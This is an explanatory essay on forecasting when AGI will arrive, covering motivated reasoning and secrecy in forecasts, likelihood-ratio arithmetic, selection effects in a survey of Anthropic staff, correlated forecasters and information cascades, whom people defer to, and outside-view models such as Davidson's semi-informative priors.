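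The last part of Taylor's argument is about secrecy. She describes an organisation that thought AGI would probably arrive within 20 years, but kept many of its reasons secret because publishing them might help someone build it sooner. A colleague of hers admired this as a lie that nobody could disprove. A well-regarded person in AI risk had also discouraged her from writing publicly about the technical arguments, because getting people to think them through might speed up AI.

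Taylor blamed motivated reasoning and didn't claim that most of these people were lying on purpose. She allowed that a few researchers might have private evidence. She also said that she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had found the technical arguments for early AGI convincing. So she was trying to explain why people held a belief that she had already rejected for other reasons. Someone who finds the technical arguments stronger than she did can accept much of her account without changing their timeline.

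### The replies

In the comments, Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected to the word "scam", among other things. He was wary of using it for people who honestly report the results of unconsciously biased reasoning. Taylor replied that she didn't know how far Bernie Madoff was aware of lying, and that he ran a pyramid scheme either way. Alexander seems right about the word, since most people take a scam to involve intent. Intent matters less to someone deciding how far to trust a forecast, because bias weakens testimony even when the speaker is sincere. But it does affect the remedy, since an anonymous survey might reveal what people who shade their public forecasts really believe, but it won't help with people who have fooled themselves.

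Alexander also said that most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked in nonprofits, and that many of Taylor's targets were professors. He thought business optimism was not very relevant to someone who had never got their timeline from businesses. Another commenter answered that nonprofits and universities have incentives too, because they sell advice, and a new technology with great opportunities and dangers makes that advice more valuable.

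Companies and the safety movement have since become harder to tell apart. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a company that was built around the fear that AI could end humanity and is now public and worth $1 trillion. Someone who works there may sincerely worry about AI and also have a financial interest in its success.

Alexander's most important objection was that someone could write an equally compelling essay "proving" a bias toward long timelines, so readers shouldn't change their minds because of Taylor's. Taylor answered that she couldn't have written the opposite essay without lying, and that courts still hear cases even though lawyers can argue for anything, because some cases are stronger than others.

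Other commenters then supplied many of the arguments for the opposite essay. One wrote that long timelines were the dominant view among AI researchers, who saw them as more scientifically respectable and associated short ones with hype. The commenter said many of these researchers feared that the field would lose credibility and money if the hype collapsed, especially those who had lived through the "AI winters", when disappointed funders cut their support. The commenter also listed public statements by Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, three pioneers of deep learning, that AGI was far away. Another commenter suggested that the most comfortable position is that AGI is distant but narrower AI will be hugely useful, because researchers who hold it can still ask for funding without having to think about anything alarming. Taylor agreed that there was some pressure toward mainstream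 opinions, including fairly long timelines, and thought people could study it alongside the pressures she had described.

Taylor's evidence about critics was also weaker than it looked. Dreyfus's opponents believed that AI was advancing quickly toward human intelligence, but several of Marcus's opponents did not. Zachary Lipton, an AI professor whose tweet Taylor had quoted, explained in the comments that he was considerably more sceptical about early AGI than Marcus was. LeCun, whom she had also quoted, regularly told the public that truly intelligent machines were very far off. Taylor's claim was about the effect of the field's habits, and she said explicitly that Marcus's opponents weren't promoting early dates. But people who habitually defend deep learning against outsiders can still have long timelines, so the habit is weak evidence about the overall direction of the bias.

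Secrecy could make forecasts too early or too late. One commenter pointed out that scientists once had good reasons not to discuss openly whether nuclear weapons were possible. A researcher who sees how two existing techniques might combine into something dangerous has a similar reason to keep quiet, and can't prove it without giving the idea away. If people with strong arguments for early AGI don't publish them, the case for it will look weaker than it is. But an organisation can also claim secrecy to hide weak reasons for its forecast.

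Commenters suggested two partial remedies. A forecaster could publish the whole probability distribution and say how much of it rests on reasons they can't share, or both sides could rely on an intermediary they trust. METR played roughly that role in 2026 when it used internal data to assess the pace of research at Anthropic, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

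People who work on AI safety may plan for early AGI even if they think it unlikely, because work on a problem is worth more when there is little time to solve it. That can be a sensible way to set priorities, but people who hear only the plans may mistake them for a forecast.

About six years after the essay appeared, a commenter who had expected public enthusiasm for AI to crash returned to the thread and wrote that they had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact. They said AI's promoters, "whatever their incentives", had been right in 2019 that people underrated it. This shows that people with an obvious interest in a claim can still be closer to the truth than those who discount it. It doesn't vindicate the 73% of executives, whose ten-year window runs until 2029.

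### How much is a biased forecast worth?

A listener can discount a biased speaker without ignoring them. The amount depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the speaker would say something if it were true, divided by the probability that they would say it if it were false. The listener multiplies their prior odds by this number:

odds after hearing the speaker = odds before × likelihood ratio.

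Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is near, or odds of 1 to 4. The head of an AI company then announces that it is near. The listener thinks this person would make the announcement 90% of the time if it were true, but also 60% of the time if it were false, because the claim attracts investors. The likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.375 and the probability rises only to about 27%.

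A ratio of 1 would leave the listener at 20%. A lower figure would be justified only if the speaker were more likely to announce early AGI when it isn't coming than when it is.

Pressure against speaking can make a forecast more informative. A researcher who risks looking foolish or alarmist by predicting early AGI will probably keep quiet if their evidence is weak, but may speak up if it is strong. If the researcher would speak up 45% of the time when AGI is near and 10% of the time when it isn't, the ratio is 4.5, and the same listener should move from 20% to about 53%.

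The pressure changes the ratio only if its effect on speakers depends on their evidence. If it silences half of all speakers, whatever evidence they have, both probabilities halve and the ratio stays the same.

| Speaker | Announces if AGI is near | Announces if it isn't | Belief after an announcement | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a motive to announce | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
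| Has the same motive, but pressure silences half of all speakers | 45% | 30% | 27% | 16% |
| Faces pressure that mostly silences people with weak evidence | 45% | 10% | 53% | 13% |

Pressure may also select for people who enjoy attention or don't mind being wrong. Their willingness to risk speaking up would then be a poor guide to the strength of their evidence.

When a speaker has a strong motive to announce early AGI, their failure to do so is informative. In this example, it lowers the listener's probability of early AGI from 20% to 6%, as the last column of the table shows. An AI company employee who says AGI is decades away therefore deserves more attention than one who says it is close.

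The same arithmetic applies to people with a reason to be cautious. Suppose a professor would call AGI distant 90% of the time if it were distant and, because long timelines sound more respectable, 60% of the time if it were near. Someone who sees a 20% chance that AGI is near should lower it only to about 14% if the professor calls AGI distant, but raise it to 50% if the professor calls it near.

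All these results depend on numbers that nobody has measured. In the example of the company head, changing the 60% to 85% puts the listener at 21%, and changing it to 30% puts them at 43%. Taylor and Alexander were in effect arguing about such numbers without having any. Combining the opinions of several speakers is harder still, because some may have copied theirs from others.

### Selection into AI companies

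An AI company can end up with a staff who expect AGI soon without pressing anyone to say so, because people who think AI is about to transform the world have more reason to join than people who expect little from it. Even if they are all sincere, a poll of the staff will reflect both what they have learned and who chose to apply.

Anthropic is a clear case. It says in a statement of its views on AI safety that its founders started the company because they believed AI might have an impact comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps beginning within the coming decade. It also concedes there that almost everyone who has made such a claim about their own work has been wrong.

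In August 2026 Anthropic asked its staff and the American public mostly the same questions about AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of US adults. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the full report, gives the details. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults, and 1,334 Anthropic employees from every department answered an internal poll. Both groups considered eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, and said when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional. The question was about technical ability, not whether anyone would use AI for the task. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do but disagreed about what it would be able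 to do in the future.

The two polls aren't fully comparable. The public sample came from an opt-in online panel, and the researchers weighted it to match the adult population, but they didn't weight the staff poll. Adults could also answer "don't know". Between 12% and 21% did, depending on the question, and the researchers excluded those answers. Counting them would reduce the 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults, the figure was 44%. None of this comes close to explaining a gap of 52 percentage points.

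For selection alone to explain why Anthropic's employees differ from the American public, people who already expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 would have to be about 16 times as likely as others to join the staff. That is a large factor, but Anthropic doesn't hire from the general public. If 70% of the people it might plausibly hire already held this view, a factor of a little over four would be enough, which is easy to believe given the company's founding story. The 70% is only an illustration, because nobody seems to have polled the people Anthropic might have hired.

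The other explanation is that staff know something outsiders don't. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee, counting only agents that people were using interactively. Individual employees' output also rose as they adopted new AI tools, so the increase can't just be due to the best workers adopting them first. In the expectations survey, 59% of staff said that AI cut the time needed for tasks it suits by at least three-quarters, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work.

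Sacher and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The researchers conclude that the groups differ in their experience of AI and don't seem to have different theories of the labour market. When they put everyone's answers into an economic model, the median adult's answers implied US economic growth of 5.4% in 2030, and the median employee's implied 17.1%. Beliefs about how much time AI saves, which people can observe at work, contributed the most to that difference.

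This is reasonable evidence that experience shapes what staff expect from the economy, but weaker evidence about why they expect AI itself to improve so fast. Two groups can agree on how AI affects jobs and still disagree about its rate of progress for many reasons, including who joined the company. The agreement on present abilities is ambiguous too. If staff were relying mainly on secret knowledge of much stronger systems, they should have rated today's AI well above the public's estimate, unless they were thinking only of released models. They may instead have a better sense of how fast AI is improving, having watched successive models change their own work. But someone who joined Anthropic because they already expected fast progress would have given the same answers.

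Later events support the staff's view. About three months after they answered, Claude and Levent Alpöge produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, and a proof is different from a chemistry experiment, but a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 now looks much more likely than most of the public thought in August. Selection may be part of the reason the staff did well. If people who understood early how fast AI would improve were more likely to join AI companies, selection would make the staff better informed as well as unrepresentative.

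Money could also have influenced the answers or the decision to publish them. Sacher and colleagues published the results on 16 October, and Anthropic's *Announcements* page shows that the company began presenting its shares to investors on 10 November. Staff had given their answers in August, so the timing isn't evidence that anyone changed them. But a company about to sell shares has a reason to publish results that make its product look powerful, and employees who own shares have a reason to believe those results. However, the report also connects AI with unemployment, which makes it less likely that the company meant it as advertising.

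For an outsider, the 91% is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. A company founded on the expectation of rapid progress would probably employ mostly people who share that expectation, whether or not it was correct, so the likelihood ratio isn't far above 1. The changes in the same employees' output are more useful evidence, because they don't depend on what those employees believed when they applied. They show that AI has made people at one company more productive at certain kinds of work, but that isn't enough to show that AGI is near.

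### What data would settle it?

A company could fairly easily separate the effect of selection from that of inside knowledge. It could ask new employees for their forecasts before they start and every year afterwards, and ask the same questions of people who turned down a job or left. If selection is the main cause, most of the gap between employees and outsiders should be there on the first day. If employees learn something on the job, their forecasts should move away from those of similar people outside, although social pressure at work could also cause that. To separate learning from social pressure, the company could show its internal evidence to outside forecasters under a confidentiality agreement and see whether their forecasts also moved.

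Determining whether these pressures push forecasts earlier or later overall requires a wider sample. Alexander suggested asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying. Such a survey would include professors who fear sounding alarmist as well as employees who fear sounding sceptical. Comparing anonymous forecasts with signed ones from the same kinds of people would show how much they adjust their views in public, and in which direction.

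Neither survey would detect self-deception, because people who have fooled themselves give the same answer in private as in public. To detect it, researchers could record forecasts along with each forecaster's employer and source of funding, then compare the forecasts with what happens. If money makes forecasts earlier, company forecasts should turn out too early more often than those of equally well-informed outsiders. If fear of embarrassment is the stronger influence in universities, academic forecasts should turn out too late. Researchers could begin testing this with forecasts of next year's AI abilities, well before anyone knows when AGI will arrive.

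## How much of the agreement is independent?

Agreement can mislead even when nobody has a motive to skew a forecast, because the people who agree may all have got their view from the same source. A commenter under the forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022) described a case from 2018, in which more than a dozen people had said that AI would soon pass a certain threshold. When the commenter asked why, they answered that smart people they trusted were saying so. The claim was traced back to Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind.

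Hassabis was right, and AI passed the threshold about a year later. But anyone who had counted his one forecast as a dozen separate ones would have been too confident.

### Counting independent opinions

Averaging forecasts helps because people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Suppose a typical forecaster misses the date of an AI milestone by ten years. If 100 such forecasters make unrelated errors, their average will typically miss by only one year. But if they all rely on the same flawed trend, averaging can't remove the error that trend causes.

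Let r be the average correlation between the forecasters' errors, so that r is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same error. For n equally accurate forecasters, each with error variance σ², the variance of their average is σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. A group of m fully independent forecasters would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent forecasters that the group is worth:

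effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* credits this formula to Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). At r = 0.3, 100 forecasters count as 100/30.7, or about three, independent ones, and their average typically misses by five and a half years instead of the one year expected if all 100 were independent. Recruiting more forecasters barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r.

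| Average correlation of errors | 10 forecasters count as | 100 forecasters count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Nobody can measure r for AI timelines until the milestones arrive. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human crowds on other questions. Broomell and Budescu report much higher figures for experts, including 0.60 among *Time* magazine staff forecasting the magazine's page sales and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. But those are correlations between the experts' opinions. Competent experts will have similar opinions partly because they are all roughly right, so these figures can't be used directly in the formula. People who forecast AGI tend to read the same reports and talk to one another, so 0.3 is a plausible guess for r.

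Asking several chatbots adds little independent evidence. Spiro put 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to three older models from different companies and found an average error correlation of 0.77, which would make the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. That probably overstates how much the models share, because Spiro measured each error as the gap between the model's probability and the outcome, scored as 0 or 1. By that measure, two models that answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

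The formula also assumes that everyone is equally accurate. Someone who picks dates at random is independent, but their forecasts are useless. Among people who know something, however, an unusual perspective can help more than a little extra skill. Broomell and Budescu cite work by Hogarth showing that a new expert adds more by lowering the group's average correlation than by having the best individual record. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examined expert forecasts whose outcomes were known and found that agreement among the experts did not predict how well the panel had done.

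### How a wrong consensus can form

Sensible people who want only to be right can still end up agreeing on something false. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes a hypothetical queue of people who each choose between two options. Each person has some private evidence and can see what everyone ahead of them chose, but not why. An informational cascade begins when it becomes rational to ignore one's own evidence and follow the others.

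Suppose the question is whether AGI is near, that both answers start out equally likely, and that each person's private evidence points the right way 70% of the time. Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2020), in *How Fragile Are Information Cascades?*, assume that people follow their own evidence when the total is evenly balanced. The queue then goes like this:

1. The first person follows their own evidence.
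2. The second person does too. If their evidence conflicts with the first person's answer, the two cancel out, and the tie rule applies.
3. If the first two gave the same answer, the third person repeats it whatever their own evidence suggests, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone behind them learns nothing from this and so does the same.
4. If the first two disagreed, their answers cancel out, and the third person is in the position of the first.

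Both members of a pair are right 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both are wrong 9% of the time. Otherwise they disagree and the process starts again. The chance that the queue eventually settles on the wrong answer is therefore 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%, however many people join it. A cascade has started by the tenth person about 99% of the time. If 100 people instead all shared their evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

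The 1992 paper settles ties with a coin toss, which makes the second person's answer less informative and raises the chance of a wrong cascade to about 25%.

A respected first speaker can make things worse. A later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), describes a case where the first person's evidence is very slightly better than everyone else's. The second person then follows the first even when their own evidence disagrees. So does everyone after that, and everyone's choice depends on one person's evidence, which in this example is wrong nearly 30% of the time. The Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, avoided this by having its judges vote in reverse order of seniority. A research group could do the same when it discusses timelines.

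AI forecasters aren't quite in this position. They publish their arguments as well as their conclusions, they can change their minds, and a forecast of 2031 gives more information than a yes or no. According to the survey, people eventually settle on the right answer if they can see all the earlier evidence. But people can see an argument without checking it. One commenter on the 2022 forum post warned that people often think a technical argument has persuaded them when they are trusting the person who made it. The commenter added that an argument has usually passed through several filters before anyone hears it, and asked whether the speaker would have mentioned the counterarguments.

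Cascades are also fragile, because they rest on so little evidence. Peres and colleagues proved that a group can avoid getting stuck on the wrong answer if its members occasionally ignore the crowd and act on their own evidence. Few members need to do this, since the best number grows only with the logarithm of the group's size.

### Whom do people defer to?

The 2022 forum post described a suspicion that everything the community knew about timelines came from "the same (e.g.) ten people", while its members treated each other's forecasts as independent impressions. The post advertised a survey to find out who those people were, and 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum answered that October. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members work on AI risk.

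The survey asked people whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. According to *Deference on AI timelines* (2023), the two most common answers were the respondents' own inside view and Ajeya Cotra, whose computation-based model was then the best-known forecast. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano (an AI safety researcher), Eliezer Yudkowsky (who had been writing about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s) and Holden Karnofsky (of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy). Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order only slightly.

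The survey's organisers grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views rested on similar assumptions or arguments. So the five leading names, excluding the respondents themselves, were more like three sources.

These results are only suggestive. The respondents were volunteers, and probably not typical even of the two forums. The survey didn't record how much weight they gave each person, so someone who put 90% on Cotra's view counts the same as someone who put 40% on it. Respondents also had to decide for themselves how much checking turns deference into a view of one's own. One reader thought that social desirability had inflated the number of people claiming an inside view, and suggested that the survey showed whom people *claim* to defer to. Another, in the LessWrong thread *Did people say why they deferred to these people?*, admitted that even a view that felt like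 their own was heavily influenced by dates they had heard from Cotra and Kokotajlo.

No later survey seems to have repeated the question, though the answers have probably changed. Kokotajlo was in the second group in 2022 and has since become much more prominent through *AI 2027*.

### Saying whom one defers to

The 2022 post recommends that people who haven't formed their own view name the person they are deferring to instead of just giving a median. It suggests they might say, for example, that they put their own numbers into Cotra's model after half an hour's thought and got 2030, but don't know whether they accept its assumptions. Or they might say that they have no independent view and don't know whom to trust. The post also suggests asking other people how they arrived at their dates.

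Tsvi Benson-Tilsen makes a similar case in *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), using his own career as the example. If someone had asked him in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he would have given a long explanation of how it might help people control AI. He now wishes he had said that he was doing it mainly because Yudkowsky was, and also that it seemed interesting and he knew mathematics. The long explanation was true too, but it hid how many people had made the same choice for the same reason. He thinks the field therefore put too much into technical research and too little into persuading people not to build AGI, which he calls a correlated failure.

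He sees the same problem in timelines. Most of the resources for reducing AI risk go to work that presumes AGI is less than a decade away, and he thinks this consensus is somewhat overconfident and less of a consensus than it looks. He complains that he can only take "potshots at an amorphous unaccountable ooze" because people don't say whose views they are relying on. If they said they expected AGI soon because Alice and Bob did, he could examine Alice's and Bob's arguments.

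In the comments, Wei Dai, who had criticised Yudkowsky's strategy for years, objected to the example of Yudkowsky, whom Benson-Tilsen had called the best strategic thinker on the subject. Dai thought several of Yudkowsky's mistakes were obvious at the time, and that people who meant to spend their careers on AI risk could have studied the strategic questions for themselves. Benson-Tilsen answered that he had often told newcomers to defer less, but that each of those questions could take up a career, so people can only choose which ones to stop deferring on first.

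Saying "I got this from Yudkowsky" takes one extra sentence and helps listeners a lot. It lets them see when ten forecasts are really one, so that they stop overcounting, and it tells them whose argument to check. But Dai was right that such labels have limits. They don't add independent opinions, so the group still needs some people to work through the question themselves.

### The case for deferring

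Few people have the time or training to build a timeline forecast, and even those who do rely on others for most of their inputs. Winkler and Clemen (2004) note in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* that averaging several experts' forecasts tends to improve accuracy and reduces the risk of a bad forecast, although each additional expert helps less than the one before. Someone who knows little about AI will usually do better by adopting the average of several thoughtful forecasts than by trusting a theory they formed quickly themselves.

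The cascade model also gives individuals a reason to defer. Someone late in the queue who follows the crowd is right 84% of the time, compared with 70% if they rely on their own evidence. But the people behind them are worse off for never learning what that evidence was.

One way around this is to keep two forecasts, acting on the one that takes other people's views into account and sharing the one that doesn't. A forecaster who commented on Ord's *Broad Timelines* does roughly this. The commenter gave a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years, saying this was closer to their view before deference, "to avoid deference cascades". Deferring to other experts would widen the forecast a little and move the median later, but would also raise the probability of very early dates. The commenter admitted that the two views are hard to separate, because their own came from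 talking to many people.

Deferring also requires a decision about how much weight to give to people who disagree. Eli Lifland once went through his own reasons for hesitating to accept fairly short timelines combined with a high risk from AI, and sorted them by whether they ought to affect his probabilities. He judged these reasons unjustified:

- He enjoys being a contrarian.
- He wanted children, and found it hard to accept that AI might be the likeliest thing to kill them young.
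- He was uneasy about what AI's importance would mean for the other causes he cared about.
- He disliked Yudkowsky's style.
- People who predict doom can be embarrassed but never vindicated.

He had also suspected that AI experts reached a conclusion that suited them and that everyone else knew too little, until he noticed that these suspicions gave him an excuse to dismiss anyone.

Some of his other reasons seemed potentially justified. Predictions about technology are often too aggressive, and Yudkowsky had been overconfident about dates before. The story of imminent utopia or extinction resembles a religious one. Many smart people also disagree, and even if they haven't studied the arguments, their decision not to may be informative. Lifland took this last point seriously but thought that a person has to take a position eventually.

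His list is useful for judging sceptics as well as believers. A person who rejects short timelines because they enjoy disagreeing makes the group look more diverse without adding evidence. Another commenter on the 2022 post described "anti-deference", a related habit in which people consider a critic such as Gary Marcus so unreliable that his doubts about AGI make them expect it sooner.

### Copied conclusions and shared evidence

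People can agree closely without copying or even talking to each other. In Broomell and Budescu's model, each expert's opinion is a weighted average of the same pieces of evidence, plus random error. If two experts give the evidence the same weights, the correlation between their opinions is 1/(1 + d), where d is the variance of the random errors divided by the variance of the error-free judgment. For example, if d is 0.25, the correlation is 0.8.

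Suppose 100 people expect AGI by 2032. If they all took the date from one report, a mistake in its arithmetic undermines all 100 forecasts. If they each worked through the report's data themselves, somebody would probably have caught the mistake, so their agreement is good evidence that the reasoning is sound. It is much weaker evidence that the data are right or that the report left out nothing important, because they all started from the same material.

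Spiro tried to separate copying from shared evidence by studying 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved slightly toward the answers that AI models gave, with a correlation of 0.20. But they also moved toward the actual outcomes, as forecasts should when news comes in, and after Spiro adjusted for that, no clear sign of copying remained. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it could easily have missed some copying. A study of AGI forecasts couldn't make the same adjustment yet, because the outcome isn't known.

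The best recent data on AGI forecasts show how hard it is to tell whether forecasters agree independently. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) tracks well-known forecasters who have published at least two dated predictions. Of those who changed their forecasts in 2025, all but Benjamin Todd moved them later. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it sooner. The chart combines different definitions of AGI and rounds the forecasts to four dates, so it can't show who moved first.

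New AI models came out throughout this period, and people who watch the same models should often change their minds in the same direction. But some of the movement may have been imitation. The chart's author, who also moved to an earlier date in 2026, treats other people's updates as evidence for a further update. That is reasonable for one person, but if several forecasters do it, a single impressive model can shift the group's forecasts several times. Someone could measure this by asking forecasters for a new date soon after a major release, before they see anyone else's, and asking again a month later. The first change would mostly reflect the model. If nothing else had happened in between, any further change would mostly reflect the other forecasters' dates.

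## What does the outside view say, and which past cases count?

History can provide evidence about AGI that doesn't come from other AI forecasters. An outside view requires no opinion about how AI works, but it does require similar past cases, and people disagree about which cases are similar to AGI. Depending on the cases they choose, forecasters can put AGI in the 2030s or several centuries away.

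### Where the method works

Much of the evidence for outside views comes from people predicting when they will finish their own work. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses when they would hand them in. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, excluding four who still hadn't finished two semesters later. When asked to assume everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted an average of 48.6 days, still about a week too few.

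In another of the experiments, students predicted when they would finish everyday tasks such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. They were 74% sure of their predictions for academic work but met 37% of them. Another group thought aloud while predicting. Of their thoughts, 71% were plans for the task and 7% were memories of how earlier tasks had gone.

The researchers then tested whether thinking about the past would help. They gave 123 students a one-hour computer exercise, due in either one or two weeks. Some students only predicted when they would finish. Others first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. The rest recalled this and also described how they might end up finishing the new exercise at their usual time.

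| What students did before predicting | Predicted | Actual | Average miss, early or late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 1.8 days |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 days | 6.3 days | 2.0 days |
| Recalled them and applied them to this one | 7.0 days | 7.0 days | 1.9 days |

Remembering the past didn't help by itself. The optimism disappeared only when students had to apply their past habits to the new exercise, and even then their predictions were no more accurate, because the predicted dates were too late about as often as too early. A pure outside view would have been less accurate. The students said they usually finished a little over a day before a deadline. If they had all predicted this again, their predictions would have been more than two days too late on average, whereas the predictions of students who ignored the past were about one day too early.

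In the last experiment, Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when someone else would finish a task. The observers relied more on that person's past record than people predicting their own tasks did, and they tended to guess too late. This result makes it harder to use the planning fallacy against short timelines in general. The head of an AI company forecasting its own progress is in much the same position as the thesis students, but a professor or a member of a forecasting site is closer to an observer.

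Outside views have also been applied to large construction projects, which are notorious for running late. The Sydney Opera House was due to open in 1963 at a cost of $7 million, but a smaller version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. As the Project Management Institute explains in *Planning for the planning fallacy*, the economist Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared the predicted and actual costs of many past projects. Planners can use such a comparison to correct a new estimate, for example by adding 40% to a railway's budget if past railways have typically cost 40% more than planned.

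Both kinds of evidence come from tasks that people have finished many times. A railway planner can look up hundreds of completed railways and what their builders expected. Nobody has completed an AGI project, unless today's systems count.

### A forecast from 64 failures

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) tried to build an outside view that doesn't need any completed cases. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a meeting at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Once a year, this person hears how much research and computing power has gone into AI, and that AGI doesn't exist yet. Davidson asks what probability they should give to AGI in the years ahead. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

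The simplest approach treats every year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After n failures and no successes, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next trial succeeds at 1/(n + 2). By 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI, so the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance in the 16 years to 2036.

Davidson rejects this answer because Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success. Someone who used it in 1956 would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. With trials of a month instead of a year, the 91% becomes 99%.

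He therefore replaces the 50% with a lower first-trial probability, p, which reflects how hard such projects usually are. The calculation works as though the person had already seen 1/p imaginary years of research, one of which succeeded. After n real years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(1/p + n). To find the chance of getting through k more years without AGI, one multiplies together the chances of failure in each year. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

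P(no AGI in the next k years) = (1/p − 1 + n) / (1/p − 1 + n + k).

Davidson prefers p = 1/300. With n = 64 and k = 16, the formula puts the probability of no AGI by 2036 at 363/379, or 95.8%, so the probability of AGI by then is about 4%.

Almost everything depends on p. If it is 1/100 the answer is 8.9%, and if it is 1/1,000 the answer is 1.5%. Davidson drew on four reference classes to choose it:

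- **Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build.** He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he cautiously assumes a 25% chance of success within 100 years, which makes p about 1/300.
- **Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020.** If p were above 1/100 for all of them, the method would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs each decade.
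- **Inventions that transformed work and society.** If there have been two of these in history, p should be below 1/130.
- **Notable mathematical conjectures.** Mathematicians solve about 1 in 170 of the open ones each year.

Davidson considers all four arguments fairly weak, and says that people could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. The conjectures have the best data, but he thinks they are the least relevant to AGI. They also show that a reference class can become outdated, since the rate of 1 in 170 reflects the work of human mathematicians and is unlikely to hold now that AI has begun to solve such problems.

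In Davidson's model, decades of failure are only weak evidence that AGI is far away, though people sometimes treat them as strong evidence. Sixty-four failures lower the chance of success in the next year only from 1/300 to 1/364, because someone who thought success was that unlikely to begin with has little reason to be surprised by failure. To get a figure much below 4%, they would need to have thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take many centuries.

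### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI should count for more than a year in which a few dozen do. Davidson's second version therefore defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total amount of AI research done so far. The number of American researchers in all fields had grown by about 4.3% a year and the number of AI papers by about 11%, so one year of AI research counts for roughly two and a half ordinary years. The 64 years of failure then count as about 159 years and the next 16 as about 40, and the same formula gives a probability of 8% instead of 4%.

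The third version counts increases in the computing power used for the largest training run. Between 1956 and 2020, the price of computing fell by a factor of about 100 billion. Davidson assumed that it would fall another hundredfold by 2036, and he considered two budgets for the most expensive training run by then, $100 million and $100 billion. If the count starts in 1956, these budgets give probabilities of about 7% and 13%. His central estimate is higher, at 15%, mainly because he gave half the weight to starting the count much later. The reason for a later start is that a failed attempt on a computer far weaker than a brain may tell us little about attempts on stronger ones.

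| What counts as a trial | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson combined the three versions and assigned a 10% probability to AGI being impossible. This gave an overall probability of AGI of 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

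A commenter on the LessWrong post *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* objected that there is no clear-cut "first trial" of building AGI and called the approach "useless". It is odd to assume that AGI was as likely in 1957 as in any later year, but changing that assumption has little effect on the result. Davidson also tried a version in which AGI needs several independent achievements, which makes success very unlikely in the early years. When he kept the chance of success in the first 100 years the same, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with 100. The original assumption therefore slightly understates that chance.

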